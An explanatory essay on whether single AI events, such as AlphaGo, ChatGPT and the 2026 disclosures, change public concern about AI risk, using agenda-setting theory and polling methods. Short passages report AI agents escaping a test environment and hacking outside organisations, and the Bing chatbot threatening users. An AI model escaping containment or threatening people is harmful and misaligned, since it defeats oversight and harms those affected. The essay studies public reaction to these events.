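# How single AI capability demonstrations change public and expert concern about AI risk

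## What is a focusing event, and which AI events have been treated as one?

A focusing event is a sudden, widely noticed event that draws public and official attention to a problem. Political scientists developed the idea to explain why an oil spill or an earthquake sometimes leads governments to act on a danger that specialists had described for years. Artificial intelligence (AI) has produced widely noticed events since at least 1997, when a computer beat the world chess champion. Some people who warn about the risks of AI hope that a striking enough event will make the public and governments take those risks seriously. Research on older problems offers some support for that hope but also quite a few reasons to doubt it.

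Widely noticed AI events come in two overlapping kinds. A capability demonstration is a public event in which an AI system does something many people did not expect it could do, such as beating a champion at a board game. An incident is a public event in which an AI system misbehaves or causes harm, such as a chatbot threatening its users, even if it shows no new ability. An event can be both, as when an AI agent (a system that carries out a task over many steps without a person directing each one) breaks out of a test and hacks a company.

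People also use the term "warning shot" for an event that reveals a danger before that danger causes irreversible harm. Applying the term requires a judgement about what the event reveals, so people can agree on what happened and still disagree about whether it was a warning shot.

### Attention, concern and salience

Suppose a tumble dryer catches fire and burns down a house. For a week the neighbours talk about little else and look up the model numbers of their own dryers, which is attention. An interviewer then phones to ask how worried they are about dryer fires, and most answer "somewhat", which is concern. When the interviewer asks them to name the biggest problems facing their household, they mention the rent and a parent's health but not dryers, so the salience of dryer fires is low. Two months later the neighbours have stopped talking about the fire, but they might well answer "somewhat"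 again if asked.

Researchers measure attention to AI, concern about it and its salience in different ways. They track attention by counting news stories, web searches, social media posts or mentions in a legislature. Concern is how worried people say they are about AI in surveys. Salience is how high they rank AI among the issues that matter to them; Gallup, for instance, has long asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. A jump in searches for "AI danger" is therefore no evidence that anyone became more worried, and a poll in which most people are worried about AI does not show that they would change their vote over it. Surveys need separate questions about extinction concern, the worry that AI could end the human race, because a person can be very worried about jobs or fake videos without thinking about extinction.

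Attention and salience may move together. In their study of the 1968 US presidential election, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw found a strong correlation between the issues the news media covered most and the issues voters considered most important. But this correlation does not show how worried voters were about any of those issues.

### Downs: a spike, then a decline

The best-known account of how attention fades is *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), by the economist Anthony Downs. Downs argued that American public interest in a domestic problem follows a regular course, the issue-attention cycle, that is only loosely connected to whether the problem is getting better or worse. At first, some experts worry about a bad condition that the public has not noticed. A dramatic series of events then brings what Downs called "alarmed discovery", together with a burst of confidence that society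 can fix the problem soon. Interest declines as people gradually learn what a fix would cost and that the problem comes partly from arrangements that benefit them. Some get discouraged, some find the subject threatening and avoid thinking about it, and others get bored. By then a newer issue is usually competing for their attention, and the older problem gets little notice apart from occasional revivals of interest.

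Downs expected some effects of a spike in attention to last. The agencies and programmes that a society creates during the spike almost always outlive it, and a problem that has been through the cycle keeps a higher average level of attention, effort and general concern than one the public has never discovered. Applied to AI, his account implies that attention and concern should jump after an event, fall over the following months, and settle somewhat above the old level. Either a complete return to the old level or a rise that never faded would count against the account.

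It is less clear whether AI is the kind of problem the cycle describes. Downs limited the cycle to problems that generally have three features: most people do not suffer much from them, the arrangements behind them benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and they are not intrinsically exciting, or no longer are. AI benefits powerful companies and many users, and so far its serious harms have probably fallen on a minority, but it fits the third feature less well. Downs's example was the American city riots of the 1960s, which held public attention while television showed them every night and lost it once they stopped or the media covered them less. AI developers keep producing exciting events by releasing more capable systems, so a new event may interrupt the decline in attention that follows an earlier one. Downs also had in mind harms that already existed, such as poverty and smog, while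 much of the worry about AI concerns systems that nobody has built yet.

### Kingdon: a window that needs more than an event

Downs's cycle is mainly about the public. Work on when governments take up a problem usually starts with the political scientist John Kingdon. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) traces the term "focusing event" to his 1984 book on agendas and public policy. Kingdon described three streams of activity that run more or less independently: problems, policies and politics. Problems compete for officials' attention. Policies are proposals that specialists have worked out and are ready to offer as solutions. Politics covers who holds power, what interest groups want, and the "national mood", which means what elected officials believe the public wants. When a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide, a policy window opens briefly,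 and advocates can push their proposal through.

A focusing event acts on only one of these streams. It draws attention to a problem, which statistics and programme evaluations often fail to do. On Kingdon's account, then, an AI event alone would not produce a law. The same event could lead to a law in a country where a draft bill is ready and a majority wants it, but not in a country without those conditions. If Kingdon is right, much of the text of any new law should also be older than the event that got it passed. And since the national mood depends on what officials believe, a law could follow an event that left the polls unchanged, provided that politicians thought it had shifted public opinion.

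Writing on AI policy already uses this vocabulary. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argued for early transparency about frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) by drawing on the history of the oil and tobacco industries, where companies misrepresented critical data during important policy windows. In AI policy, as elsewhere, the account is better at explaining a law afterwards than at predicting one, because observers tend to recognise a window by the law passed during it, and if no law passes, they can always conclude that one of the streams was missing.

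### Birkland: which events have power

Kingdon counted crises and disasters as focusing events, but also symbols that catch on and even a policy maker's personal experience. Thomas Birkland, a political scientist who studies disasters, considers this too broad (Birkland 2018). In his tighter 1997 definition, which DeLeo and colleagues quote, a potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare. It does harm or reveals possible future harm, and the harm falls, or could fall, on a definable place or community of interest. Policy makers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time.

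The word "potential" in Birkland's definition makes it possible to test whether focusing events draw attention. If an event counted as focusing only once it had drawn attention, the claim would be true by definition. Under Birkland's definition, researchers can identify the event first and then check whether anything followed. Many disasters bring more negative coverage and official attention without the mobilisation that changes an agenda.

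According to DeLeo and colleagues, an event's power depends on how sudden and severe it is, how people frame the problem behind it, and which institutions are already in charge of the area. Birkland adds the role of advocates, who can use an event to argue more effectively for a policy. If no organised group is ready to use an event, it may have no consequences. Opposed groups can also block each other. School shootings in the United States regularly get onto the agenda but seldom change policy, because the issue is divisive and each side tries to make its own version of the problem dominate the debate.

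This suggests that an AI incident with identifiable victims should have more effect than a feat of capability, and a new kind of event more than a repeated one. Both should have more effect where an organised movement already has an explanation and a demand. The theory also allows for longer-lasting effects than Downs's cycle does. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which stayed in force after public interest in oil spills had dropped. A poll taken years after an AI event could therefore show nothing unusual even if the event's main consequence was a law still in force. However, a new law is only weak evidence that a government has learned anything, because many laws passed after disasters just give existing programmes more money.

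Isolated events tend not to open policy windows. DeLeo and colleagues cite research in which windows opened through accumulated experience of the same problem, sometimes including the experience of neighbouring jurisdictions. If AI works the same way, a careful study of any one event might find no effect even though a run of similar events had a large one.

The other concerns slow emergencies. DeLeo and colleagues concluded that COVID-19 did not meet the classic definition of a focusing event, because experts had expected a pandemic, it had no single location, and it unfolded over months. It still profoundly affected the agendas of Congress and the media. They attribute this to indicators, the running statistics officials use to follow a problem, which can build up so fast that they have much the same effect as a sudden shock. AI progress is more like a pandemic than an oil spill in this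 respect, because test scores and product releases accumulate month by month and specialists usually see the next step coming.

### Baumgartner and Jones: long stability, then a jump

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones instead set out to explain why most policies hardly change for years and then change a great deal. In their theory, called punctuated equilibrium, a policy monopoly holds during the stable periods. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes this monopoly as a set of stable conditions that control both how people define an issue and who has institutional access to it. Change can come when the monopoly breaks down.

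Baumgartner and Jones, in *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, explain the two kinds of period by two kinds of feedback. Negative feedback works like a thermostat. Pressure in one direction produces counter-pressure, so policy stays within a narrow range. Under positive feedback, one change makes the next more likely. For example, leaders notice a public worry and talk about it, which makes the public more worried, so the leaders talk about it more. The creation of Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, in 1965 was a large change of this kind.

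If AI law fitted this account, it would barely change for long stretches and occasionally change a lot, and the size of a change would be a poor guide to the size of the event before it. A minor demonstration could set off a cascade if the old arrangement was already weak, and a spectacular one could leave policy unchanged. Polls are harder to predict. In a period of positive feedback, public concern and political discussion should increase each other. For negative feedback, Baumgartner and Jones cite Christopher Wlezien's work, in which the public reacts against policy that has gone too far in one direction. By that logic, support for stricter AI rules could fall after a government adopts some, even if nobody has become less worried about AI.

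This theory is also the hardest of the four to test on AI, because its evidence comes from records that typically cover about fifty years, and lawmakers have been busy with AI for only a small part of that time. A few quiet years followed by a burst of bills would look like a punctuation whatever the cause.

All four accounts allow for a sharp rise in attention just after an event, so finding one does little to show which account is right. They differ more on what effects remain a year or several years later, and on whether those effects are in opinion or in law.

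### The events

| Date | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 11 May 1997 | IBM's chess computer Deep Blue wins its match against world champion Garry Kasparov | Demonstration |
| 9–15 March 2016 | AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beats the Go master Lee Sedol by four games to one | Demonstration |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI opens its chatbot ChatGPT to the public | Demonstration |
| February 2023 | Microsoft's new Bing chatbot threatens users and declares its love to a reporter | Incident |
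| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, a markedly more capable language model | Demonstration |
| 7 April 2026 | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and keeps it from general release | Demonstration |
| 21 July 2026 | OpenAI discloses that its AI agents escaped a test and hacked another company | Both |

The table simplifies the two events of 2026. Its date for Claude Mythos is that of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model and its test results. But a data leak had revealed the model's existence in March, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026), and the public could not use a model of that class until 9 June. Anthropic had at first judged such models too dangerous to release because of their skill at finding security weaknesses. So for two months most people knew this demonstration only by description, whereas anyone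 could try ChatGPT on the first day.

The public learned about the agent escape in stages. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed a break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI (2026) identified its own models as the source five days later. The models had escaped an isolated environment during a test of their hacking ability. ABC News reported a second case on 31 July in *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026). Any change in opinion that summer would therefore reflect the combined effect of these disclosures.

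Most events in the table fit Birkland's definition rather badly. The organisers of the Deep Blue and AlphaGo matches announced them in advance, so only the results could surprise people, and any harm the matches suggested was remote and fell on no particular community. ChatGPT comes closer because it arrived suddenly and threatened some occupations more than others. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) treats its launch as a focusing event for discussion on social media. Even the board game matches might qualify under Kingdon's looser notion, which includes symbols that catch on.

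The agent escape fits best because it was sudden, harmed a named company, and pointed to worse harm in future. Some people also already had an interpretation ready. Two days after the disclosure, ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) reported that Nate Soares, co-author of a 2025 book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, called it a warning shot and a reason not to make the models smarter. In the same article, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, gave the opposite reading. He observed that the skills that let models attack systems also help to defend them, and that stories about dangerous models suit a company that needs to raise money, since investors take them as stories about powerful ones. Other sceptics noted that OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test, so the outcome should not have been a great surprise.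 In August, OpenAI's own *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also described the incident as a warning shot "for us and for the world".

### Four things an event might change

The claim that an event "changed how people see AI" can refer to at least four outcomes, each of which needs its own evidence. Public concern is measured by surveys, and respondents can easily change their answers. Expert judgement covers researchers' and forecasters' timelines (their forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability) and their estimates of how likely AI is to do serious harm. An event that startles the public may not change these if the experts had already expected it.

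Career choice means what researchers decide to work on. Changing fields is hard, so a change would be stronger evidence of conviction than a survey answer. But it also depends on funding and vacancies, and someone can move into AI safety because jobs have appeared there without having become more worried. Government action ranges from speeches and hearings to orders, statutes and new agencies. DeLeo and colleagues distinguish policy change from the agenda, which they measure by entries in the *Congressional Record*. They studied 25 years because policy often takes a decade or more to show the effects of an event. The full policy effects of ChatGPT, and especially of the later agent escape, may therefore not be visible yet.

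## How can the effect of one event be separated from everything else?

To know whether an event raised concern, researchers would need to compare how worried people were afterwards with how worried the same people would have been on the same day if the event hadn't happened. Nobody can observe the second, so researchers estimate it from something they can observe, such as an earlier poll or a group of people who had not yet heard the news. A study's conclusion is only as reliable as this estimate. The designs below run roughly from the least reliable estimate to the most reliable.

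### Two polls either side of an event

The easiest way to estimate what opinion would have been without the event is to use a poll taken before it. If a later poll uses the same question and a similar sample, and the difference is larger than chance would usually produce, comparing the two can show that opinion changed, but not why.

Chance matters because a typical poll covers only about a thousand people. For two independent random samples, the standard error of the difference (roughly, the typical size of the error that comes from having interviewed these people and not others) is

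√(p₁(1−p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1−p₂)/n₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares who gave a given answer in each poll, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of respondents. The measured difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval.

The polling company YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will cause "the end of the human race on Earth". In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of 1,132 adult citizens on 5–7 March 2025, 37% were very or somewhat concerned. By 27–30 June, YouGov (2025) found, the share was 43% among 1,112 people. The standard error is therefore

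√(0.37 × 0.63/1132 + 0.43 × 0.57/1112) ≈ 0.021

or 2.1 percentage points, and the rise was 6 ± 4 points.

That interval is too narrow because YouGov weights its answers, counting some respondents more heavily than others so that the sample matches the population on age, education, past vote and other characteristics. Weighting makes the result noisier than a simple random sample of the same size. A standard approximation multiplies the squared standard error by one plus the squared standard deviation of the weights. In March that standard deviation was 0.921, so the factor is about 1.85 and the interval widens by its square root, 1.36. If June's weights were similar, as YouGov's matching error margins for the two polls suggest, the rise was 6 ± 5.5 points. Rounding could also have shifted the reported rise by almost a point in either direction, and a true reading of 5 points would be within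 the margin of error.

The margin of error for a change between two polls is larger than the margin for a single poll (about 4 points here), because both polls have errors. Readers often compare the change with the single-poll margin by mistake. The March survey also contained about 25 separate items on AI. Even if no opinion had changed, one comparison in twenty would, on average, look significant at the 95% level, and an article about the results will naturally feature the items that moved.

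### Did an event cause the rise of spring 2025?

None of the landmark events described earlier happened between the two polls. The nearest were GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude Mythos in April 2026. Between the polls, OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May, and either of these lesser events could be proposed as the cause of the rise. But YouGov did not attribute the rise to any event, and its other results give little reason to do so.

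The June figure was a return to an earlier level. YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) recorded 46% three weeks after the release of GPT-4, and YouGov recorded 43% that November. A year later the share had fallen to 36%, according to the trade publication MarketingProfs. YouGov's *AI* (2026) recorded 45% the week before the Mythos announcement.

| Dates of survey | People | Very or somewhat concerned |
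|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| 5–7 March 2025 | 1,132 | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% |

Anyone who credits the rise of 2025 to an event also owes an explanation of the fall in 2024, when no famous event reassured people about AI. (The series is not perfectly uniform, because some of the surveys covered all adults and others only citizens.)

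General pessimism was also rising before March. The share of Americans who expected AI to have a negative effect on society was 34% in December 2024, 40% in March, 41% in April and 47% in June. Worry about work did not rise with it. In June, 35% of workers were concerned that they would lose their job or some of their hours to AI, the same as in July 2023, and the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their industry had fallen from 48% in August 2024 to 31%. A single alarming event is unlikely to explain all of these changes.

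Either extinction concern rose by several points without a landmark event, or it rose by less and the rest of the measured increase was due to chance. If a famous demonstration had happened in May 2025, the difference between the same two numbers would have looked like its effect, and many people would have reported it that way.

### A longer series

With many polls instead of two, researchers can estimate the trend before an event, project it forward, and check whether opinion afterwards departs from the projection. Unlike a comparison of two polls, this method, called an interrupted time series, can account for a change that was already under way.

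On YouGov's question about society, pessimism rose by about two points a month from December 2024 to March 2025. At that rate it would have reached 47% in late June, exactly what YouGov found. Someone comparing only the March and June polls might attribute the seven-point rise to an event, but the trend from December to March accounts for all of it.

The same line also shows how a time series can mislead. Extended to April 2026, it predicts that about 65% of Americans would be pessimistic. YouGov found 45% in August 2025 and 46% the following April. A researcher who trusted the line would have concluded that some event in between had reduced pessimism by almost 20 percentage points. Two readings are far too few to establish a trend, but researchers studying opinion on AI rarely have many more. According to Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026), comparable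 long-run data on AI opinion is rare, and two of the few exceptions are YouGov trackers with new results only twice a year. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, drew on a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies and still listed the lack of high-quality tracking studies as a critical gap.

Even a long, frequent series cannot separate an event from anything else that happened in the same week.

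### Asking the same people again

A panel survey polls the same people before and after an event, and uses each person's earlier answer as an estimate of what they would have said without it. This removes the risk that the second poll reached more anxious people. It also shows how many people changed their minds in each direction, which two separate polls cannot. A net rise of six points in concern could mean that 6% of people became concerned and nobody calmed down, or that 20% became concerned and 14% calmed down.

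Panels also measure change more precisely, because people tend to give similar answers in both waves. If r is the correlation between a person's answers in the two waves, the standard error is multiplied by roughly √(1−r). For illustration, a correlation of 0.6 would reduce the ±4 points in the YouGov example to about ±2.6 before weighting.

In a panel survey, researchers question the same people more than once and link their answers. Two YouGov polls are not a panel survey merely because YouGov draws its respondents from a standing panel of volunteers.

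Repeated interviews can introduce their own errors. Someone who answered twenty questions about AI in March may pay more attention to AI news in April, and the people who drop out between waves may differ from those who stay. A panel also can't separate the event's effect from the effects of other events in the same period, since everyone in it lived through all of them. Researchers sometimes try to solve this by comparing members who heard about the event with members who did not. But people who follow AI news differ from people who don't, and the two groups' opinions might have changed differently even without the event.

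### A survey that is already under way

Sometimes an event happens while a survey is under way. The answers people gave before it can then be used to estimate what those surveyed afterwards would have said if it hadn't happened. In *Unexpected Event during Surveys Design*, Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández reviewed more than 40 such studies and did one of their own, on French people's satisfaction with their government before and after the *Charlie Hebdo* attack of January 2015. Because the two groups answer only days or weeks apart, slower changes have little time to affect the comparison.

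The design depends on two assumptions. One is that nothing except the event made the later answers differ from the earlier ones. The terrorist attack in Nice in 2016, for instance, took place during the Bastille Day celebrations, so a change in political attitudes could have come from the attack or from the national holiday. An existing trend causes a similar problem. If pessimism is already rising by two points a month, the later part of a long survey will look more pessimistic whatever date is used to split it. Some of the measured effect may also come from the reaction to an event, such as a government statement or hostile press coverage. For AI incidents this probably can't be avoided, because most people learn of an agent's escape only from a company's account and journalists' treatment of that account.

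The other assumption, which is usually false, is that chance determined who answered early and who answered late. Muñoz and colleagues found that in 18 of 21 countries in the European Social Survey, people who took more attempts to contact were interviewed significantly later. Older people and people without jobs tended to answer early. Researchers can check whether the two groups match on such characteristics and adjust for differences, but only in characteristics they measured. The event may also change who is willing to answer. A frightening story about AI could well make worried people more willing to complete a survey about AI, and concern would then appear to rise even if nobody had changed their mind.

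The timing of AI events is a further difficulty, because the design needs an event that respondents did not expect and that nobody timed with public opinion in mind. The AlphaGo match was scheduled in advance, so people could form a view before it began. Companies choose their release dates, and often their disclosure dates, and may prefer a week when the public is receptive or distracted. A break-in that the victim discloses unexpectedly fits the design better.

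Most such studies also provide little evidence of how long an effect lasts, because the survey ends within weeks. *The Longitudinal Unexpected Event during Survey Design* (Bargsted, 2025) explores combining the method with panel data, which would let researchers survey the same people again later.

### A randomised experiment

In an experiment, a researcher might randomly assign half of the participants to read an article about an AI demonstration and the other half to read an article about something else, then ask everyone how worried they are. With enough participants, the two groups differ on average only in what they read, so a difference in worry can be attributed to the article. An experiment rules out the effects of other events more completely than any other design because both groups live through the same events.

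An experiment can still be too small to support its conclusion. In April 2023 YouGov randomly gave 1,000 people one of three versions of a question about pausing some AI development for six months. Support for a pause was 57% with a bare question, 61% with a version that quoted an open letter's warning of "profound risks to society and humanity", and 60% with one that also included the critics' reply. YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect. But only about 333 people saw each version, and by the formula above the difference between two such groups has an interval of about ±7.5 points even before weighting. The experiment could easily have missed an effect as large as the rise of spring 2025.

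Experiments also can't show whether a real event worried people, only that a description of it can. Participants read a text that many of them would have scrolled past, and they usually answer questions minutes later. If the event is already famous, the comparison group knows about it too, which makes the measured effect smaller. And researchers can't randomly assign people to the weeks of coverage and conversation that follow a real event.

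### Several events between two polls

Even the better observational designs fail when events come close together. A change in opinion between a poll in November 2022 and another in April 2023 could be due to ChatGPT, the Bing chatbot's threats or GPT-4. A monthly poll could not have separated the effects of the three disclosures of July 2026. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported a Quinnipiac University poll in which 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a little under a year. The increase is large enough to take seriously, but dozens of AI stories could have contributed to it.

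### Changes in the question

A change in question wording can by itself produce a rise in measured concern. In April 2026, as the table shows, 45% of YouGov's respondents were concerned that AI would end the human race. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could "potentially threaten human survival". The first poll came before the Mythos announcement and the agent escape, and the second came after both. The 28-point difference is not a reliable measure of how much concern rose, because a threat to survival is a much weaker claim than the end of the human race, and the two pollsters recruit people in different ways.

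Other question formats give lower numbers. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reported that 27% of registered voters called human extinction from AI likely. When YouGov asked people in August 2025 to choose up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction, 16% chose robots or AI. Part of the gap comes from the word "concerned", which covers both people who expect a catastrophe and people who think one is unlikely but would be terrible.

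The Quinnipiac figure of 73% comes from *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), which compares five high-quality American surveys of general attitudes to AI. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five, but the size of each group depended heavily on the answers offered. Pew Research Center offers a middle answer, which 37% chose, while only 9% were more excited than concerned. Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more good or more harm, and 34% said more good. Percentages from different pollsters therefore can't be compared directly, even when the polls agree on the direction of opinion.

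Wording can also change within one pollster's series. Pew Research Center (2026) asks about the increased use of "artificial intelligence (AI)" in daily life. In 2021 it asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and first explained that such programs learn tasks humans typically do, like recognising speech or pictures. Pew reports all the results as one trend, and Roser notes the difference. The effect of the wording change is unknown, since nobody seems to have tested both versions on the same population at the same time. If a study uses 2021 as the baseline for ChatGPT's effect, the change it measures may be partly due to the new wording.

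YouGov's extinction question produced the same result when the poll's design changed. Critics objected that in the first poll of April 2023 it came after a question that quoted the open letter's warning. Days later YouGov removed that lead-in, let people say that extinction by AI was impossible, and listed AI beside eight other possible causes. The result was again 46%. The pause question was less stable, with identical wording getting 69% support in the first poll and 61% in the second. The later figure comes from a small group, but the gap suggests that changing the surrounding questions can affect answers even when the wording stays the same.

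### Who is in the sample

The standard-error formula applies to random samples. YouGov's samples are not random because its respondents chose to join its panel. Pew Research Center (2025) instead draws residential addresses at random and invites people from them, so nearly every adult has some chance of selection.

Roser left opt-in polls out of the comparison because their errors can be extreme. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to its probability sample, 3% did. Careless clicking is a likely reason, and it distorts estimates of rare beliefs the most. Concern about extinction is not rare, so an error that large seems unlikely there, but the ±5.5 points calculated above still don't include any bias from who chooses to take part.

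A constant bias does little harm to estimates of change, because it affects both polls and mostly cancels out. It does not cancel if different kinds of people volunteer for each poll. Probability samples also need weighting, which usually widens the margin of error. A simple random sample of 1,330 people would have a margin of ±2.7 points, but the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) reports ±3.5 for its survey of that size.

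### Choosing the event afterwards

AI companies now release or disclose something notable nearly every month, so any rise in concern will come shortly after one of these events. A researcher who starts with the polls and then searches the news for an explanation will always find one, and will overlook the events that no rise followed. This selects events by their apparent effects, a circularity Birkland tried to avoid by speaking of "potential" focusing events. A simple check is to make the same before-and-after comparison around dates with no notable event. If concern moves by six points about as often around those dates, a six-point change after a demonstration does not show that the demonstration had an effect.

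### Studying the next event properly

A convincing study would have to begin before anyone knew what the event would be. Researchers would publish their questions, their analysis plan and a rule for which events count, such as any AI story whose news coverage passes a set level. They would ask separately about concern, extinction concern and salience, always in the same order. They would also ask about a worry unrelated to AI, such as a pandemic. If that worry rose just as much, a general bad mood would be the likelier explanation.

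The survey would then have to be running before the event, to provide a baseline. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) shows that this is practical, since the firm tracked attitudes daily in an online panel of more than 10,000 Americans from April to August 2025. The ideal design is a rolling cross-section, which assigns interview dates at random, so the people who answer before an event should be similar to those who answer after it. Some baselines exist only by luck. The second wave of Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) closed on 19 July, two days before OpenAI's disclosure.

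The main expense is the large sample needed to detect small changes. Two polls of about 1,100 people each, weighted like YouGov's of March 2025, have an 80% chance of detecting a change only if the true change is at least about 8 points. Detecting a 3-point change with the same reliability would take about 4,200 people per poll without weighting, or about 7,800 with similar weighting. Re-interviewing the same people would reduce these numbers. It is also the best way to learn whether an effect lasts, with follow-ups after perhaps one, six and twelve months. An experiment on new participants in the first days, before everyone had heard the news, could test whether the story itself worries people.

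Strong evidence of an effect would be a jump in concern about AI within days of the event, with no similar jump in concern about an unrelated issue or around dates when nothing notable happened. The jump should be larger among people who had heard the news. If follow-up surveys still found the increase a year later, it would be hard to explain as a brief burst of attention.

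## Did AlphaGo's victory in 2016 make people more worried about AI?

AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol drew a huge burst of attention in South Korea and probably made many people there more worried about AI, at least for a while. The available evidence can't establish how large the rise in worry was or how long it lasted. Pollsters knew about the match in advance and could have asked South Koreans how worried they were about AI before and after it, but nobody seems to have done so. The evidence consists of press coverage, a small interview study, several polls that nobody repeated soon afterwards, and a fairly full record of what governments did next.

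### Five games in Seoul

Lee had dominated professional Go, a board game in which players surround territory with stones, for about a decade. He played AlphaGo five times at a Seoul hotel between 9 and 15 March 2016. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Between AlphaGo and ChatGPT*, people in the hall sighed when he resigned the first game after 186 moves. He won only the fourth game.

In *8 years later*, an account for Google's blog, Lee recalled that he had expected an easy victory in a casual experiment. The Korea Herald's *Reality check* reported that he had been confident of winning 5–0. Other top professionals had also expected an overwhelming human win, as Lynn, of the University of British Columbia, noted when AlphaGo led 2–0. Their confidence was reasonable given the evidence they had. AlphaGo's one known victory over a professional was against Fan Hui, the European champion,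 who held the second of the nine professional ranks, while Lee held the ninth and highest.

A few people were more cautious. In *AlphaGo's Artificial Intelligence*, a Korean policy paper that appeared the month before the match, Kim, Ahn and Chu (2016) wrote that people had expected humans to stay ahead at Go for some time, but that this might prove wrong surprisingly soon. Zhu (2016), in *AlphaGo's First Win over Lee Sedol*, interviewed the Chinese master Jiang Zhujiu after the first game. Jiang had always thought that machines would win one day, but he had not expected it in the first game and thought the program would need until the fifth to learn.

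AI researchers were surprised for a different reason. Many had expected such a victory to be about ten years away. The computer scientist Stuart Russell explained why in *AlphaGo and AI Fears* (Conn, 2016), an article for the Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from technology. Chess programs search through possible moves and score the resulting positions. Go has more possible sequences of moves than atoms in the universe, so researchers assumed this approach would work less well there. They expected a program would first have to break the board into parts, as human players do, and then recombine them to judge a move.

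AlphaGo did not need that step. It combined tree search, neural networks and reinforcement learning (learning from rewards), all of which had existed for years, and used more computing power than earlier programs. Russell concluded that existing techniques might be more powerful than researchers had thought. Victoria Krakovna, a machine learning researcher and co-founder of the institute, went further and suggested that fewer breakthroughs might remain before general AI. But Conn also reported that researchers did not expect AlphaGo to lead to humanity's destruction any time soon and took the threat to jobs more seriously.

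### What was the "AlphaGo shock"?

The match drew wide attention. Google reported that tens of millions of people in China watched the games live and that a hashtag about the match got 200 million page views on Weibo. Sales of Go boards jumped in South Korea, and more people in the United States searched for the rules of Go. These are Google's own figures, but no other evidence suggests that the audience was small.

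Korean newspapers wrote about fear of AI almost immediately. Gizmodo's *AlphaGo's Domination Has South Korea Freaking Out About Artificial Intelligence* quoted two headlines collected by *New Scientist*, one about the "horrifying evolution" of AI and the other about a spreading AI "phobia". Jeong Ahram, the lead Go reporter for *JoongAng Ilbo*, said that the night after the first game was very gloomy and that many people drank. An editorial in *The Korea Herald* said that many Koreans feared for intellectual jobs and some for human existence, but called these fears overblown.

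Such reports are decent evidence that some people were frightened, because several journalists independently described the same mood. They don't reliably show how common the fear was, since a newspaper can run a headline about a phobia without surveying anyone. Gizmodo also reported that adults and children were flocking to Go academies. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes sadness among Go players but says most reactions were positive, because players liked the program's new style of play.

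The phrase "AlphaGo shock" is also ambiguous, since it could mean worry about AI or worry that South Korea was behind in developing it. The day after the last game, *JoongAng Ilbo* ran an editorial under that title, which Korea JoongAng Daily published in English as *The AlphaGo shock*. The editorial predicted that AI would replace people in some areas sooner than anyone thought, but its main complaint was that South Korea had relied on hardware, especially memory chips, and fallen behind in software. The Korea Herald made the same complaint, citing a state institute's 2015 scores for AI technology, which gave South Korea 75, the United States 100, Europe 89.9 and Japan 89.3.

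Maeng (2018), in *"Alphago Shock" and AI's Effect on Korean Society*, compared what experts and the media expected before and after the match, and argued that this ambiguity was useful to the people who used the phrase. The "shock" became linked to another vague term, the "Fourth Industrial Revolution", which the World Economic Forum had promoted just before the match. Maeng argued that the vagueness of both terms created a "strategic misunderstanding" that helped keep the discussion of AI going. The number of times newspapers mentioned the shock would therefore be a fairly good measure of attention but a poor measure of concern about AI.

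The available Korean poll results came after the match. Korea Exposé's *AlphaGo and Our Future*, written about a year later, reported that 76% of South Koreans feared that technological change would threaten their jobs and that nearly nine in ten expected the Fourth Industrial Revolution to shrink the job market. Without earlier results for comparison, these figures don't show whether concern rose, or by how much. Any rise may also have been partly due to other influences, because the government had been talking about the Fourth Industrial Revolution for a year and both main camps in a presidential election had discussed it.

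### Twenty-two interviews

*Us vs. Them* (2017), a paper from CHI, a conference on how people interact with computers, comes closest to studying how the match changed people's view of AI. It draws on interviews with 22 people about how they understood AI and how their views changed during the match. They spoke of AlphaGo as an "other", as if it were comparable to a human, and dreaded that it might come back as a threat to their existence. The paper describes their relationship with AlphaGo as confrontational.

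Interviews can show what people are afraid of, which polls usually miss. *Us vs. Them* is good evidence that some people who followed the match were afraid of a hostile machine.

The study cannot show that this fear became more common. It has no earlier interviews for comparison, so any account of how someone's view changed depends on their memory, and people often misremember their past opinions. The sample is also far too small to estimate how common the fear is in the population. Even if the researchers had picked 22 people at random and half had expressed dread, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 29% to 71%.

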